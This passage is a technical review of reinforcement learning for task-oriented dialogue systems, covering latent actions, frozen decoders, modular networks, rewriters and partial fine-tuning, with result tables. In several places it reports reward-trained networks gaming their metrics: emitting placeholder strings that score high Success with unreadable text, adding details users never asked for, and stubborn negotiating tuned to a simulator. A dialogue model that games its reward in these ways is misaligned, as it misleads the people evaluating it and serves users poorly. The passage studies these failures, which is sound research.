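The method uses codes instead of words as actions, and it also stops training the decoder. Either change might protect the wording. Choosing codes requires fewer decisions, which reduces noise in the updates, and a fixed decoder keeps its grammar however noisy the updates are. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the policy gradient on codes automatically leaves out the decoder.

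Two further experiments would separate the effect of choosing codes from the effect of fixing the decoder. One would keep words as the actions but train only the encoder. The other would use codes as the actions and train the decoder as well.

The comparison also depends on a word-level baseline that other researchers did not reproduce. *LAVA* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2020) and *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) both compare networks trained on MultiWOZ with and without latent actions. The table shows their results after reinforcement learning.

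| Experiment by | Word-level BLEU | Word-level Success | Latent-action BLEU | Latent-action Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.8 | 79.2% |
| Lubis and colleagues | 15 | 75.2% | 12 | 78.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 14.1 | 86.6% | 12.0 | 85.0% |

Success rates can be compared only within a row, because Wang and colleagues used a newer version of the scoring script. Latent-action BLEU is about 12 in all three experiments. Word-level BLEU ranges from 1.4 to 15 and is higher than latent-action BLEU in two of them.

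Differences in learning rate, choice of saved version or amount of imitation could explain this range. A BLEU of 14 doesn't rule out broken replies. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the word-level network gives the same train number and price several times in one turn. Still, word-level training on this task evidently doesn't have to damage the language as badly as it did in 2019. Latent actions seem to make the outcome more predictable, but BLEU falls by about a third from its original value.

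### Codes the decoder cannot read

Since the decoder doesn't change, the whole drop in BLEU must come from the choice of codes. Some of the drop may be harmless, because a network that offers a booking where the human clerk asked a question will score lower even if its sentence is perfect. But the encoder may also choose codes unlike any the decoder was trained on, and nothing guarantees that the decoder will produce well-formed text from those.

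Reinforcement learning with Gaussian codes was unstable and often diverged, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that the codes had moved outside the range the decoder was trained on. Gaussian codes are unbounded, and in 200 dimensions they can easily leave that range. Suppose the decoder was trained on codes made up of 200 independent standard normal numbers. The length of such a code, the square root of the sum of its squares, is nearly always close to $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If reinforcement learning raises every mean by 1, no single number is unusual, but the typical length becomes $\sqrt{400}=20$, about eight standard deviations above the typical length in training.

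Categorical codes can't drift out of range in this way, because each variable must take one of the 20 values used in training. The variables can still form combinations the decoder wasn't trained on, since the 8,438 training dialogues cover only a tiny fraction of the ten trillion possibilities.

*Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a fixed decoder is not enough to prevent broken text. With Gaussian codes trained on MultiWOZ and the decoder frozen, the network could reach top Success rates with a BLEU of effectively zero. When a user asked for a hotel booking's reference number, the reply was a long string of placeholders for hotel names, phone numbers and references, followed by dozens of repetitions of a hotel name and "-ly". (Nekvinda and Dušek trace the suffix to the data, where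 some preprocessing scripts turn "moderately" into a price placeholder followed by "-ly".) Another user wanted only an address, and the reply repeated the same attraction's address, postcode and phone number until it broke off mid-sentence.

Longer replies succeed more often, as in word-level training, so the reward favours codes that make the decoder produce long, rambling text. Vlastelica and colleagues compare the decoder to a video game whose bugs a player trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit. They also found that the encoder drifted towards codes that are extremely rare under the prior.

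They used two remedies. One is a KL penalty on the codes:

$$r=\text{success}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $\pi(z\mid c)$ is the encoder's current distribution over codes. In the example above, raising all 200 means by 1 adds 100 to the divergence, so it costs $100\beta$. Unlike a penalty on distance from a reference model, this one ignores the conversation. It keeps codes in the region the decoder can read but doesn't favour the right code for a particular user.

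The other remedy stores successful replies from earlier in training and mixes them into later updates. This replay improved BLEU more than the penalty did, and combining the two worked best, but too much replay limited the network's exploration. With both remedies, the network reached 95.9% Success and a BLEU of 10.3, so they prevented a collapse but did not restore the original wording. A categorical version reached 92.1% Success and a BLEU of 14.3. Gaussian codes can therefore outperform categorical ones on the reward, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues found, but their replies still departed further from the original wording.

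### Codes learned from replies

Lubis and colleagues looked for the weakness in the codes. Under the lite objective, the encoder produces a code from the conversation alone, so the code might describe the situation more than the action to take. They added a second task that requires knowledge of replies, in which an extra encoder compresses a human reply into a code and the decoder reconstructs the reply from it. They used this task in several ways, shown here for categorical codes. BLEU before reinforcement learning was 18 or 19 in every case.

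| How the codes are learned | Success before RL | Success after RL | BLEU after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite objective only | 57.3% | 78.2% | 12 |
| Replies first, then tune all weights on dialogues | 58.6% | 77.1% | 12 |
| Replies first, then train only a new dialogue encoder | 54.7% | 79.9% | 12 |
| Codes of human replies replace the fixed prior | 58.0% | 83.4% | 12 |
| Both tasks in alternation | 51.1% | 81.0% | 10 |

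The best version penalises the dialogue encoder for choosing a code far from the code of the actual human reply. Its codes also form a more orderly space. When the researchers moved step by step from the code for a hotel offer to the code for a taxi confirmation, most replies along the way were also about booking. With the lite objective alone, the replies in between included restaurant addresses and general offers of help.

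Better codes raised Success by five points but did not improve BLEU. In the third row of the table, the decoder was trained only to reconstruct human replies and then stayed fixed, yet BLEU fell to 12. This suggests that the drop in BLEU depends more on what the reward measures than on how the decoder was trained.

Under the newer scoring script, the best version reached 94.8% Success, compared with 82.3% for the human clerks. It seems unlikely that the network served users better than the clerks did. On MultiWOZ 2.1, a release of the same conversations with corrected labels, its Success was 83.6%. Lubis and colleagues caution that a test with real users is still needed.

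### Training the generator as well

Wang and colleagues object to leaving the generator fixed. They argue that training only the choice of action will raise Success without improving comprehensibility, because Success counts only placeholders. Their system, HDNO, uses the reward to train both the choice of action and the generator. It treats a code as an "option", a term from hierarchical reinforcement learning for a high-level action that lasts several steps. The policy chooses the option, and the generator carries it out word by word. HDNO uses Gaussian codes, and its generator receives the conversation as well as the code.

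Training updates the policy while the generator stays fixed, then updates the generator while the policy stays fixed. Updating both at once could go wrong. Suppose a user asks for a phone number and the policy picks code 1, which the generator turns into an address, when code 2 would have produced the phone number. Either the policy can switch to code 2 or the generator can swap the meanings of the two codes, and either change alone would fix the error. If both happen in the same step, the policy picks code 2, but the generator now writes an address for it.

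Wang and colleagues prove that, with accurate estimates of the reward, alternating the updates never makes the result worse. This guarantee matters mainly for large steps, since a small enough step along both gradients at once also raises the expected reward. In practice, alternating still helped a lot.

HDNO also adds a reward for wording. A separate language model, which the researchers call a discriminator, scores each word by its log-probability given the previous one:

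$$r_{\text{total}}=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{success}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{language}}$$

The table gives results for the original MultiWOZ. On that data, the researchers rescaled both rewards to a common range and then used a weight $\alpha$ of 0.0001.

| Training | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 69.5% | 62.0% | 19.10 |
| Both parts at once | 83.2% | 73.5% | 19.82 |
| In turn, success reward only | 96.1% | 84.2% | 18.51 |
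| In turn, success and BLEU | 95.6% | 83.3% | 18.99 |
| In turn, success and language model | 96.4% | 84.7% | 18.85 |

In the same experiment, HDNO matched the latent-action network's Success rate of 85.0% and scored almost seven BLEU points higher. So freezing the decoder isn't necessary to keep the wording intact, and the results of Vlastelica and colleagues show that it isn't sufficient either.

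The language-model reward can't be the main reason. BLEU was already 18.51 with the success reward alone, and it varied between 18.50 and 19.04, in no clear order, across four values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.005. Alternating updates between the two parts isn't the reason either, because BLEU was highest when both were updated together.

A low sampling temperature probably contributed. According to the appendix, HDNO samples words at a temperature of 0.1 during reinforcement learning, which raises each word's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A word twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable. The generator therefore almost always outputs the most probable word and rarely produces the accidental repetitions that a reward could reinforce. Reinforcement learning also lasted only one pass through the data, so the generator may not have changed much, even though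 it could.

Thirty people rated the replies to 31 randomly chosen turns from 1 to 5 for fluency and appropriateness. HDNO scored best, with a particularly large lead over latent actions on appropriateness. A sample conversation suggests why. A user asks for a taxi, and the latent-action network says it has booked one and gives the contact number. It repeats this after the user mentions an arrival time, and again after the user names the destination and asks for the car type and number. Each sentence is grammatical, but the encoder chose a poor code, which doesn't lower the Success rate as long as the contact number appears somewhere.

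HDNO's replies vary little, which BLEU and ratings of single turns would miss. Vlastelica and colleagues compared nine systems, and HDNO used the fewest different words (103) and three-word sequences (315). MarCo, trained only by imitation, used 319 different words and 3,002 different sequences. Nekvinda and Dušek recommend measuring this variety even for booking systems, because it indicates how natural a system will seem over longer use.

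### Actions specified by hand

Instead of learned codes, He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used dialogue acts that people had defined. Their system has three parts:

- A parser turns each message into an act by simple rules, so "I am willing to pay $15" becomes a proposal with a price of 15.
- A manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, chooses the next act from fewer than ten types and fills in a price or a division of items.
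- A generator looks up messages that people wrote for the same act in a similar context, picks one and inserts the new price.

Because people wrote the sentences, the wording can't become ungrammatical. It can still be unsuitable, since an act such as "inform" doesn't specify what information to give, and the generator has to infer it from the earlier messages.

The researchers tested the system on DealOrNoDeal and on a new collection, CraigslistBargain, in which 6,682 pairs of people haggled over items from real advertisements. They trained word-level and act-level networks to maximise their own gain, the fairness of the deal, or the length of the conversation, without the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used. People then chatted with each network and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human its behaviour was. Human partners scored 4.3 on CraigslistBargain and 4.6 on DealOrNoDeal.

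| Training | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | DealOrNoDeal, words | DealOrNoDeal, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Reward for own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

On CraigslistBargain, the word-level network trained for its own gain used its three most frequent sentences for 81.6% of its output. For the networks trained for fairness and for length, three sentences made up 100%. One of these networks, acting as the buyer, repeatedly wrote "it's in good condition condition" about the seller's fitness tracker.

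This is better evidence than the automatic scores on MultiWOZ, because it comes from people in live conversations. But it has the same confound, since the act-level system has a smaller set of actions and also uses sentences written by people. Either could explain the higher ratings.

Sound wording also did not make the networks good negotiators. On CraigslistBargain, both networks trained for their own gain got their full target price whenever they closed a deal, but the word-level network closed only 31% of its negotiations and the act-level network only 22%. The act-level network had learned to insist on its offer, which works on a simulated partner but annoys people. A version without reinforcement learning, which used hand-written rules to set prices and make small compromises, closed 75% and scored 3.6 for human-likeness.

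Zhao and colleagues object that hand-made acts suit only simple domains, where someone can list every useful action in advance. Learned codes avoid that work, but a developer can't read and overrule them as they could a hand-made act such as "propose, 15".

### Hidden actions in large models

In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) added a different form of learned codes to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. They reported that the generated text varied more in meaning than with reinforcement learning on tokens. Researchers have so far tested such methods only at moderate model sizes, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

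Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, adapted the approach to models that converse about images. Training has three stages:

1. One module looks at the next token in a human text and assigns it one of 128 codes. A second module, the language world model, learns to predict that token from the preceding text and the code.
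2. A policy learns to predict the code without seeing the next token.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose codes that lead to higher rewards, while the language world model stays frozen.

The model chooses a new code for every token, so a 200-token reply still takes 200 decisions, but each decision is among 128 codes instead of about 152,000 tokens. In the 2019 method, a whole reply depended on one choice among about $2^{43}$ combinations. Here a 200-token reply allows $128^{200}=2^{1400}$ sequences of codes. This gives the policy much finer control, but also many more ways to steer a frozen generator into repetition.

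Li and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion weights on role-playing and personalised conversation, using four reinforcement learning algorithms. A language model rated the replies, and models trained on latent actions scored 4% higher on average than models trained on tokens. The gain suggests that good replies are easier to find among a smaller set of options. But the models trained on tokens scored almost as well, so their wording had evidently not collapsed, and the result is only weak evidence about whether latent actions prevent degenerate text.

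## Separate dialogue modules frozen during reinforcement learning

With latent actions, a network learns its own division between choosing what to say and wording it. Mehri and colleagues instead took the division from older booking systems, which engineers built as a chain of separate components. In their Structured Fusion Network (SFN), each component, or module, is a small neural network, and a higher-level network writes the reply. The researchers trained the modules on human dialogues and froze them before reinforcement learning, which changed only the higher-level network. Every word is still a separate action, so if the replies stay fluent, latent actions can't be the reason.

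### Three modules

MultiWOZ comes with labels for the steps between a user's message and the clerk's reply. The belief state, which summarises what the user has asked for, is a list of 94 zeros and ones. A second list, with 593 entries, records the dialogue acts in the reply, such as giving a restaurant's phone number. With these labels, Mehri and colleagues could train each module separately:

- The understanding module reads the conversation and predicts the belief state.
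- The dialogue manager takes the belief state and the result of a database search, and predicts the acts for the reply.
- The generator takes the acts, the belief state and the database result, and writes the reply one word at a time. It is a language model whose starting state depends on those three inputs.

Each module learns from correct inputs. For example, the generator trains on the acts the human clerk performed, not on the dialogue manager's predictions.

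The simplest way to use the modules is to connect them in a chain, but this produced a BLEU of only 7.55 and a Success rate of 36.1%. The researchers' own ordinary encoder–decoder network reached 20.36 and 59.5%. The generator wrote well when it received the correct acts, with a BLEU of 28.97, but it had not been trained on wrong ones. In a 2019 conference talk recorded by SuperLectures, Mehri named the dialogue manager as the weakest module. Its task is also the least well defined, because a clerk who knows what the user wants could reasonably offer a restaurant, ask about the price or suggest a booking.

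### The network above the modules

The upper network has an encoder, a middle layer and a decoder, and each receives the output of one module. The encoder reads the belief state alongside every word of the conversation. The middle layer, which sets the decoder's starting state, receives the predicted acts. The decoder receives the generator's scores for the next word through cold fusion, the gate that Sriram and colleagues developed for speech recognition:

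$$h_t^{\text{NLG}}=\mathrm{DNN}\big(l_t^{\text{NLG}}\big)$$

$$g_t=\sigma\big(W[s_t;\,h_t^{\text{NLG}}]+b\big)$$

$$s_t^{\text{CF}}=[s_t;\;g_t\circ h_t^{\text{NLG}}]$$

$$y_t=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{DNN}(s_t^{\text{CF}})\big)$$

Here $l_t^{\text{NLG}}$ lists the generator's scores for every word in the vocabulary at step $t$, and a small network, written DNN, turns it into the shorter list $h_t^{\text{NLG}}$. The upper decoder's state is $s_t$, and the gate $g_t$ again sets how much of the language model's information gets through. Another small network turns the combined list $s_t^{\text{CF}}$ into $y_t$, the probabilities of the next word. The chosen word then goes back into both the upper decoder and the generator, so they continue from the same sentence.

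In speech recognition, the added language model captured only which words tend to follow which. The generator here also takes the planned acts as input, so its scores already favour a particular reply. If the acts include giving a phone number, the scores favour a sentence containing one, and the upper decoder can follow or override them.

Mehri and colleagues argue that the upper network doesn't have to relearn the structure of a dialogue, because the modules supply it. They also wanted the upper network to work reasonably well if someone removed a module, so they gave it the conversation and the database result directly. These aims conflict, because an upper decoder that can write replies without the generator must have its own implicit language model, stored in weights that reinforcement learning will change.

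### Frozen modules in supervised training

The researchers compared several ways of training the system on human replies. In the table, "fine-tuned" modules continue to train on the replies along with the upper network. "Multitasked" modules do the same but also continue to train on their original tasks. The shared network has no upper network and learns all the tasks at once with one set of weights.

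| Network | BLEU | Inform | Success | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder–decoder | 20.36 | 66.5% | 59.5% | 83.36 |
| Modules in a chain | 7.55 | 70.3% | 36.1% | 60.75 |
| Shared network | 17.51 | 71.5% | 57.3% | 81.91 |
| SFN, frozen modules | 17.53 | 65.8% | 51.3% | 76.08 |
| SFN, fine-tuned modules | 18.51 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 89.31 |
| SFN, multitasked modules | 16.70 | 80.4% | 63.6% | 88.71 |

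(The table omits a chain whose modules the researchers fine-tuned. The paper lists it with exactly the baseline's Inform, Success and combined score, and that combined score doesn't match the chain's BLEU, so the entry is probably a copying error.)

With its modules frozen, the SFN scored 13 points lower than it did with them fine-tuned, and lower than the ordinary network. A frozen generator still relies on correct acts, and the upper network has to work around the mistakes that follow from wrong ones. Fine-tuning lets the generator adapt to the acts it actually receives. According to Mehri and colleagues, it also lets the system ignore parts of the structure, such as an act that doesn't help predict the reply.

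No version of the SFN matched the ordinary network's BLEU. The modules helped the system give the right information but not word it as the clerks did. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained both kinds of network on 2,000 examples from other topics and only 50 about restaurants, then tested them on restaurants. The SFN's Inform rate was higher, at 47.2% against 35.7%, but its BLEU was lower, at 7.44 against 10.22. The researchers suggest that pleasantries such as "happy anniversary" are hard for a structured model because the act labels don't cover them.

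These experiments also left out the understanding module, one of the three. Mehri and colleagues replaced its predicted belief state with the correct one for a fair comparison with earlier systems, which had used the correct state. When they used the prediction instead, the fine-tuned SFN's combined score fell from 89.31 to 83.04, slightly below that of the ordinary network, which still had the correct belief state. Two ways of combining the predicted and correct states scored even lower, at 82.78 and 76.22.

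### The reward stage

Mehri and colleagues nevertheless froze the modules during reinforcement learning, because a reward for task success does not correct the system's wording. When a system learns from human replies, every update moves its weights towards human wording, so having more weights to adjust helps. The researchers expected the frozen modules to preserve the structure, so they left out the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in.

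The procedure was close to Zhao and colleagues' word-level training on recorded dialogues, with the Success rate as the reward. The table compares the result with their networks.

| Network after reinforcement learning | BLEU | Inform | Success | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 1.40 | 80.5% | 79.1% | 81.19 |
| Latent actions | 12.80 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 93.79 |
| SFN, frozen modules | 16.34 | 82.7% | 72.1% | 93.74 |

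The SFN and the latent-action network have almost the same combined score, but the SFN's BLEU is 3.54 points higher and its Success rate is about 7 points lower.

The paper is ambiguous about which supervised SFN reinforcement learning started from, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The text refers to the best supervised network, which has fine-tuned modules, but the results table labels the modules as frozen. The researchers most likely fine-tuned the modules on human replies and then froze them. In that case, Success rose from 64.3% to 72.1% and BLEU fell from 18.51 to 16.34. If the modules were frozen all along, Success rose from 51.3% and BLEU fell from 17.53 to the same final scores.

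Because of this difference, the modules may also have lost some of their original structure before the researchers froze them. Fine-tuning on replies favors any dialogue manager output that helps to predict the reply, even if it is no longer a list of acts.

### What people thought of the replies

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read 100 conversations and rated the next reply for appropriateness from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each reply.

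| Replies from | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder–decoder | 3.00 | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| SFN before reinforcement learning | 3.02 | 44.8% | 11.0% |
| SFN after reinforcement learning | 3.12 | 44.8% | 16.0% |
| Human clerks | 3.76 | 59.8% | 34.9% |

The gain of 0.10 from reinforcement learning is small. The shares in the table imply a standard deviation of at least 1.1, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the difference between two average ratings. The lack of a drop is more informative, because strings of placeholders would surely have lowered the rating. But the workers didn't rate Zhao and colleagues' networks, so the test can't show that the SFN's replies were better than theirs.

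In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a place to eat and gives a price range and an area. The ordinary network asks for a price range. Before reinforcement learning, the SFN recommends a restaurant and offers to make a reservation. After reinforcement learning, it recommends a restaurant and gives the address, postcode and phone number, none of which the user requested. Across the paper's four examples, the reward-trained SFN provides 14 such details.

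The success reward favours extra placeholders in the SFN, as in other networks, but the SFN fits them into complete sentences. It also produced odd sentences before reinforcement learning. For a user looking for entertainment, it generated "the [attraction_name] is a [value_count]".

### What protected the wording

Mehri and colleagues credit the explicit structure for the higher BLEU, but their experiment can't separate the effect of structure from that of freezing, because the reward-trained SFN had both. The paper doesn't report an SFN whose modules also changed during reinforcement learning, which would show whether structure is enough by itself. It also doesn't report an ordinary network with some layers frozen, which would show whether freezing is enough without dialogue modules.

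Small updates may also explain why the model kept its grammar. The learning rate was 0.005 in supervised training and 0.00001 in reinforcement learning. The researchers used the Adam optimiser for both, which changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so each reward update was about 500 times smaller than a supervised one. An ordinary network might also keep its grammar if its weights changed this slowly.

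The SFN also gained less reward, with its Success rate rising about 8 points from the fine-tuned starting point, compared with 18 for Zhao and colleagues' word-level network. That network may also have produced readable English when its Success rate was only 72%. A language constrained reward curve, which shows the best reward at each level of perplexity, would allow a fair comparison, but Mehri and colleagues don't give one.

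The size of the SFN's improvement also depends on the baseline. Its BLEU of 16.34 is far above Zhao and colleagues' 1.4, but only one or two points above the 14 to 15 that other researchers later obtained from word-level networks.

Extra labels could explain part of the SFN's advantage in supervised training. Its modules learned from dialogue-act labels, which the ordinary network did not have. When an audience member at the talk raised this, Mehri agreed that the architecture alone might not explain the advantage, and said that using the extra supervision was part of the paper's purpose.

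There is also a reason in the equations to doubt that the frozen generator guarantees anything. Every weight between its scores and the final word probabilities belongs to the upper network. In a simplified version, the score of word $w$ is

$$k\,\log p_{\text{gen}}(w)+u_w$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the frozen generator's probability, $k$ is the weight that the upper network gives it, and $u_w$ is the upper decoder's own contribution. Suppose the reply has just given a phone number, and the generator assigns 0.9 to a full stop and 0.001 to a second phone number. With $k=1$ and equal contributions from the upper decoder, the odds are 900 to 1 against the repetition. If training lowers $k$ to 0.5, they fall to 30 to 1. Alternatively, if $k$ stays at 1, raising $u_w$ for the placeholder by 6.8, the natural logarithm of 900, makes the two equally likely.

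Reinforcement learning can make either change without altering the generator. A KL penalty would discourage such a change, but the SFN doesn't use one. The frozen generator therefore still provides normal word patterns, but the upper network can stop using them. In Zhao and colleagues' latent-action network, by contrast, every word has to come from the frozen decoder.

HDNO, the system of Wang and colleagues, comes closest to the missing experiment with trainable modules, because the reward also trains its generator. With a success reward alone, it lost only 0.6 BLEU points, less than the SFN did. The encoder that processes the user's message was frozen during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't generate any text. A modular system can therefore keep its wording even when the reward trains its generator, although HDNO's low sampling temperature and short training probably helped.

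### The replies under a common script

Nekvinda and Dušek later used their standardised script to score the reward-trained SFN and 12 other systems. They scored the SFN as its developers had released it, without retraining it. The table compares its results with those of four other systems. MarCo and HDSA learned only by imitation, while the SFN, HDNO and LAVA (the latent-action system of Lubis and colleagues) were also trained with reinforcement learning.

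| Replies from | BLEU | Success | Different words | Different three-word sequences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | – | 90.9% | 1,407 | 25,212 | 14.1 |
| MarCo | 17.3 | 87.2% | 319 | 3,002 | 16.0 |
| HDSA | 20.7 | 79.4% | 259 | 2,019 | 14.4 |
| SFN | 14.1 | 82.3% | 188 | 1,218 | 14.9 |
| HDNO | 17.8 | 83.4% | 103 | 315 | 15.0 |
| LAVA | 10.8 | 93.5% | 176 | 708 | 13.3 |

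The SFN hadn't learned to ramble, since its replies were about as long as the clerks'. But they were much less varied, with about a twentieth as many distinct three-word sequences. Nekvinda and Dušek found that the three systems trained with reinforcement learning had the least varied output. For the SFN, the reward may not be the main cause, because its word choice was almost exactly as predictable as that of HDSA, which was trained without reinforcement learning. The conditional entropy of the next word given the previous one was 1.63 for the SFN and 1.64 for HDSA, compared with 3.37 for the clerks. HDNO and LAVA were clearly more predictable, at 0.84 and 1.27.

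MarCo scored higher than the SFN on BLEU, Inform and Success without any reward training. It also has explicit structure, since it generates a sequence of dialogue acts alongside each reply. On this benchmark, a structured system could therefore do better than the SFN without the risks of reinforcement learning.

One of the SFN's sample replies also ignores what the user has just said, a fault that none of these columns measures. The user wants an expensive restaurant in the centre and doesn't mind what kind of food it serves. Both systems give readable replies, but the SFN says how many such restaurants there are and asks what type of cuisine the user would like. LAVA gives a name, address, postcode and phone number, in nearly the same words it uses to answer a question about the botanic gardens.

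### Rewriting the output of fixed modules

Some dialogue systems contain modules that reinforcement learning can't change, such as hand-written rules or another company's service. For these systems, Ohashi and Higashinaka (2023), in *Enhancing Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Generative Post-processing Networks*, left the original modules unchanged and added a network that rewrote the finished sentence. The network was Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, and reinforcement learning changed only a small set of weights added to it. Alpaca's prompt contained the recent conversation, the planned acts, the original sentence and an instruction to rephrase that sentence so that the customer could understand it.

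Unlike the latent-action network, whose frozen decoder writes the final text, this system keeps the original generator fixed but uses the reward to train a rewriter that produces the final text. Ohashi and Higashinaka therefore added a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to keep the rewriter's language natural.

Their reward also depends on whether the simulated user understands each sentence. They keep a running record, for each kind of act, of how often being understood goes together with success:

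$$c=\frac{n(\text{understood, success})+n(\text{missed, failure})}{n(\text{all cases})}$$

Suppose the system has tried to give a phone number 100 times. The user understood it in 60 successful dialogues and 20 failed ones, and missed it in 5 successful and 15 failed ones. Then $c=(60+15)/100=0.75$. A new sentence gets a reward of 0.75 if the user understands the phone number and −0.75 otherwise. When a sentence contains several acts, the best version of the method uses the act value furthest from zero.

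The researchers also tried a pure task reward, which gives every sentence in a dialogue the same score based on the final outcome. The table shows the results with the simulated user for three generators: one that fills in human-written templates, SC-LSTM, which is a small recurrent network, and a GPT-2 model already trained with reinforcement learning to make its acts understandable. "Understood" is an F1 score that compares the acts the user recognised with the acts the system intended.

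| Generator | Success, original | Success, full reward | Success, outcome only | Understood, original | Understood, full reward | Understood, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 77.3% | 78.9% | 71.1% | 71.7 | 78.2 | 63.7 |
| SC-LSTM | 54.0% | 73.0% | 63.7% | 60.6 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-2 | 72.4% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 81.2 | 80.1 | 71.2 |

When the outcome was the only reward, the simulated user understood the two better generators 8 to 10 points less well than without the rewriter. This resembles language drift, but the rewriter could have caused the problem before any reward training. Success started low and rose during training, so the outcome reward may have been too weak to train the rewriter well. The full reward did better, and unlike the outcome reward, it takes wording into account by penalizing sentences that the simulated user can't interpret.

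Ohashi and Higashinaka had 54 crowd workers use the SC-LSTM system and 50 use the version with the rewriter. With the rewriter, 52% of workers completed their task, up from 33%, and dialogues averaged 15.1 turns, down from 17.7. They report that the gain in success is statistically significant, but they used a test for paired results although different people tried each system. An ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05.

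The workers' ratings fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.14 out of 5 for appropriateness and from 4.04 to 3.98 for satisfaction. The researchers take this as a sign that the rewriter didn't resort to unnatural sentences. In one example, it repaired a broken sentence. The user had asked for a restaurant's address and phone number, but SC-LSTM, which had not been trained on the combination of acts it received, wrote only "Their address is". The rewriter supplied both details and left out the address of a tourist attraction that the dialogue manager had included by mistake.

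### Editing every module

The rewriter can't correct a misunderstanding early in the chain unless the error is visible in the final sentence. In *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Ohashi and Higashinaka (2025) built a later version that uses one GPT-2 model with 355 million weights to edit the output of every module in turn. To teach the model to edit, they ran the original system for 10,000 turns, replaced a module's output with one from a similar turn, and had the model restore the original. In a tenth of the cases they left the output unchanged, so the model also learned when not to edit.

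During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the task. The editor lost 0.1 at each step and gained a bonus if the dialogue succeeded. A second network estimated the value of each edit separately. When the researchers instead gave all the edits in a turn the same estimate, training became unstable in its later half and ended with a lower success rate. As before, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 limited how far the editor could move from its imitation-trained version.

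In tests with a simulated user, the editor raised the success rate of all seven systems in the study. A system built on GPT-4o mini went from 62.3% to 88.3%, and one that used LAVA to write its replies went from 64.4% to 79.4%. LAVA's starting rate was far below the 94.8% Success that Lubis and colleagues had reported on recorded dialogues. The newer test defined success differently, and in it LAVA used predicted belief states and talked to a user who responded to what it wrote.

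The gains were smaller with people. For the system the researchers chose for this test, the editor raised success from 69.2% to 89.4% in simulation, but only from 46.5% to 54.2% with people. With fewer than 50 people per system, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Appropriateness ratings rose from 2.70 to 2.90 and satisfaction ratings fell from 2.63 to 2.56, but neither change was significant.

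In one of these conversations, a person asked for a good restaurant in the centre of town. The editor correctly added the location that the understanding module had missed. It then added a name and a phone number to the planned acts, although the person hadn't asked for the number. Ohashi and Higashinaka think the editor probably learned from the simulator that extra details make success more likely, and they warn that this may annoy real users. Six years earlier, Mehri and colleagues' network had also learned to add extra details when trained with a success reward.

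## Training only part of a large model

A large language model has no separate dialogue modules to freeze, but researchers can still keep most of its weights fixed during reinforcement learning, usually to save memory. Whether this also prevents broken text depends on how much the weights still being trained can change the output.

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Within a layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into scores, and softmax converts these into a probability for each possible next token.

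The simplest form of partial training freezes the lower layers and trains the upper ones. Another freezes the whole model and inserts adapters, which are small trainable networks, between its parts. The most popular form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-1 update, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so there are only 8,192 weights to train. For an input $x$, the update adds $\gamma B(Ax)$, which always lies along the direction of $B$ and whose size depends on how well $x$ matches $A$. Higher ranks allow more directions. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the model at first writes exactly as it did before.

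$W$ itself stays the same, but the model uses $W'$, and every entry of $W'$ can change.

### One free number at the output

An extreme case shows why fixed weights do not fix the output. Suppose that training can change only a bias, a constant added to each token's score. A token starts with probability 0.001 at every step, and training adds 10 to its score. Its new probability is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10}+0.999}\approx 0.96$$

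The model now writes this token 96% of the time, in runs that average 23 copies, because one number overrides the effect of the billions of weights that still encode English grammar.

If the token is a placeholder and a five-word reply succeeds when it contains at least one copy, the success rate rises from 0.5% to almost 100%. A fully trainable network could get the same reward by learning to write the placeholder once, in the right place. The bias can't do that, because it is the same at every position. Training fewer weights can therefore leave an unreadable solution as the only one available.

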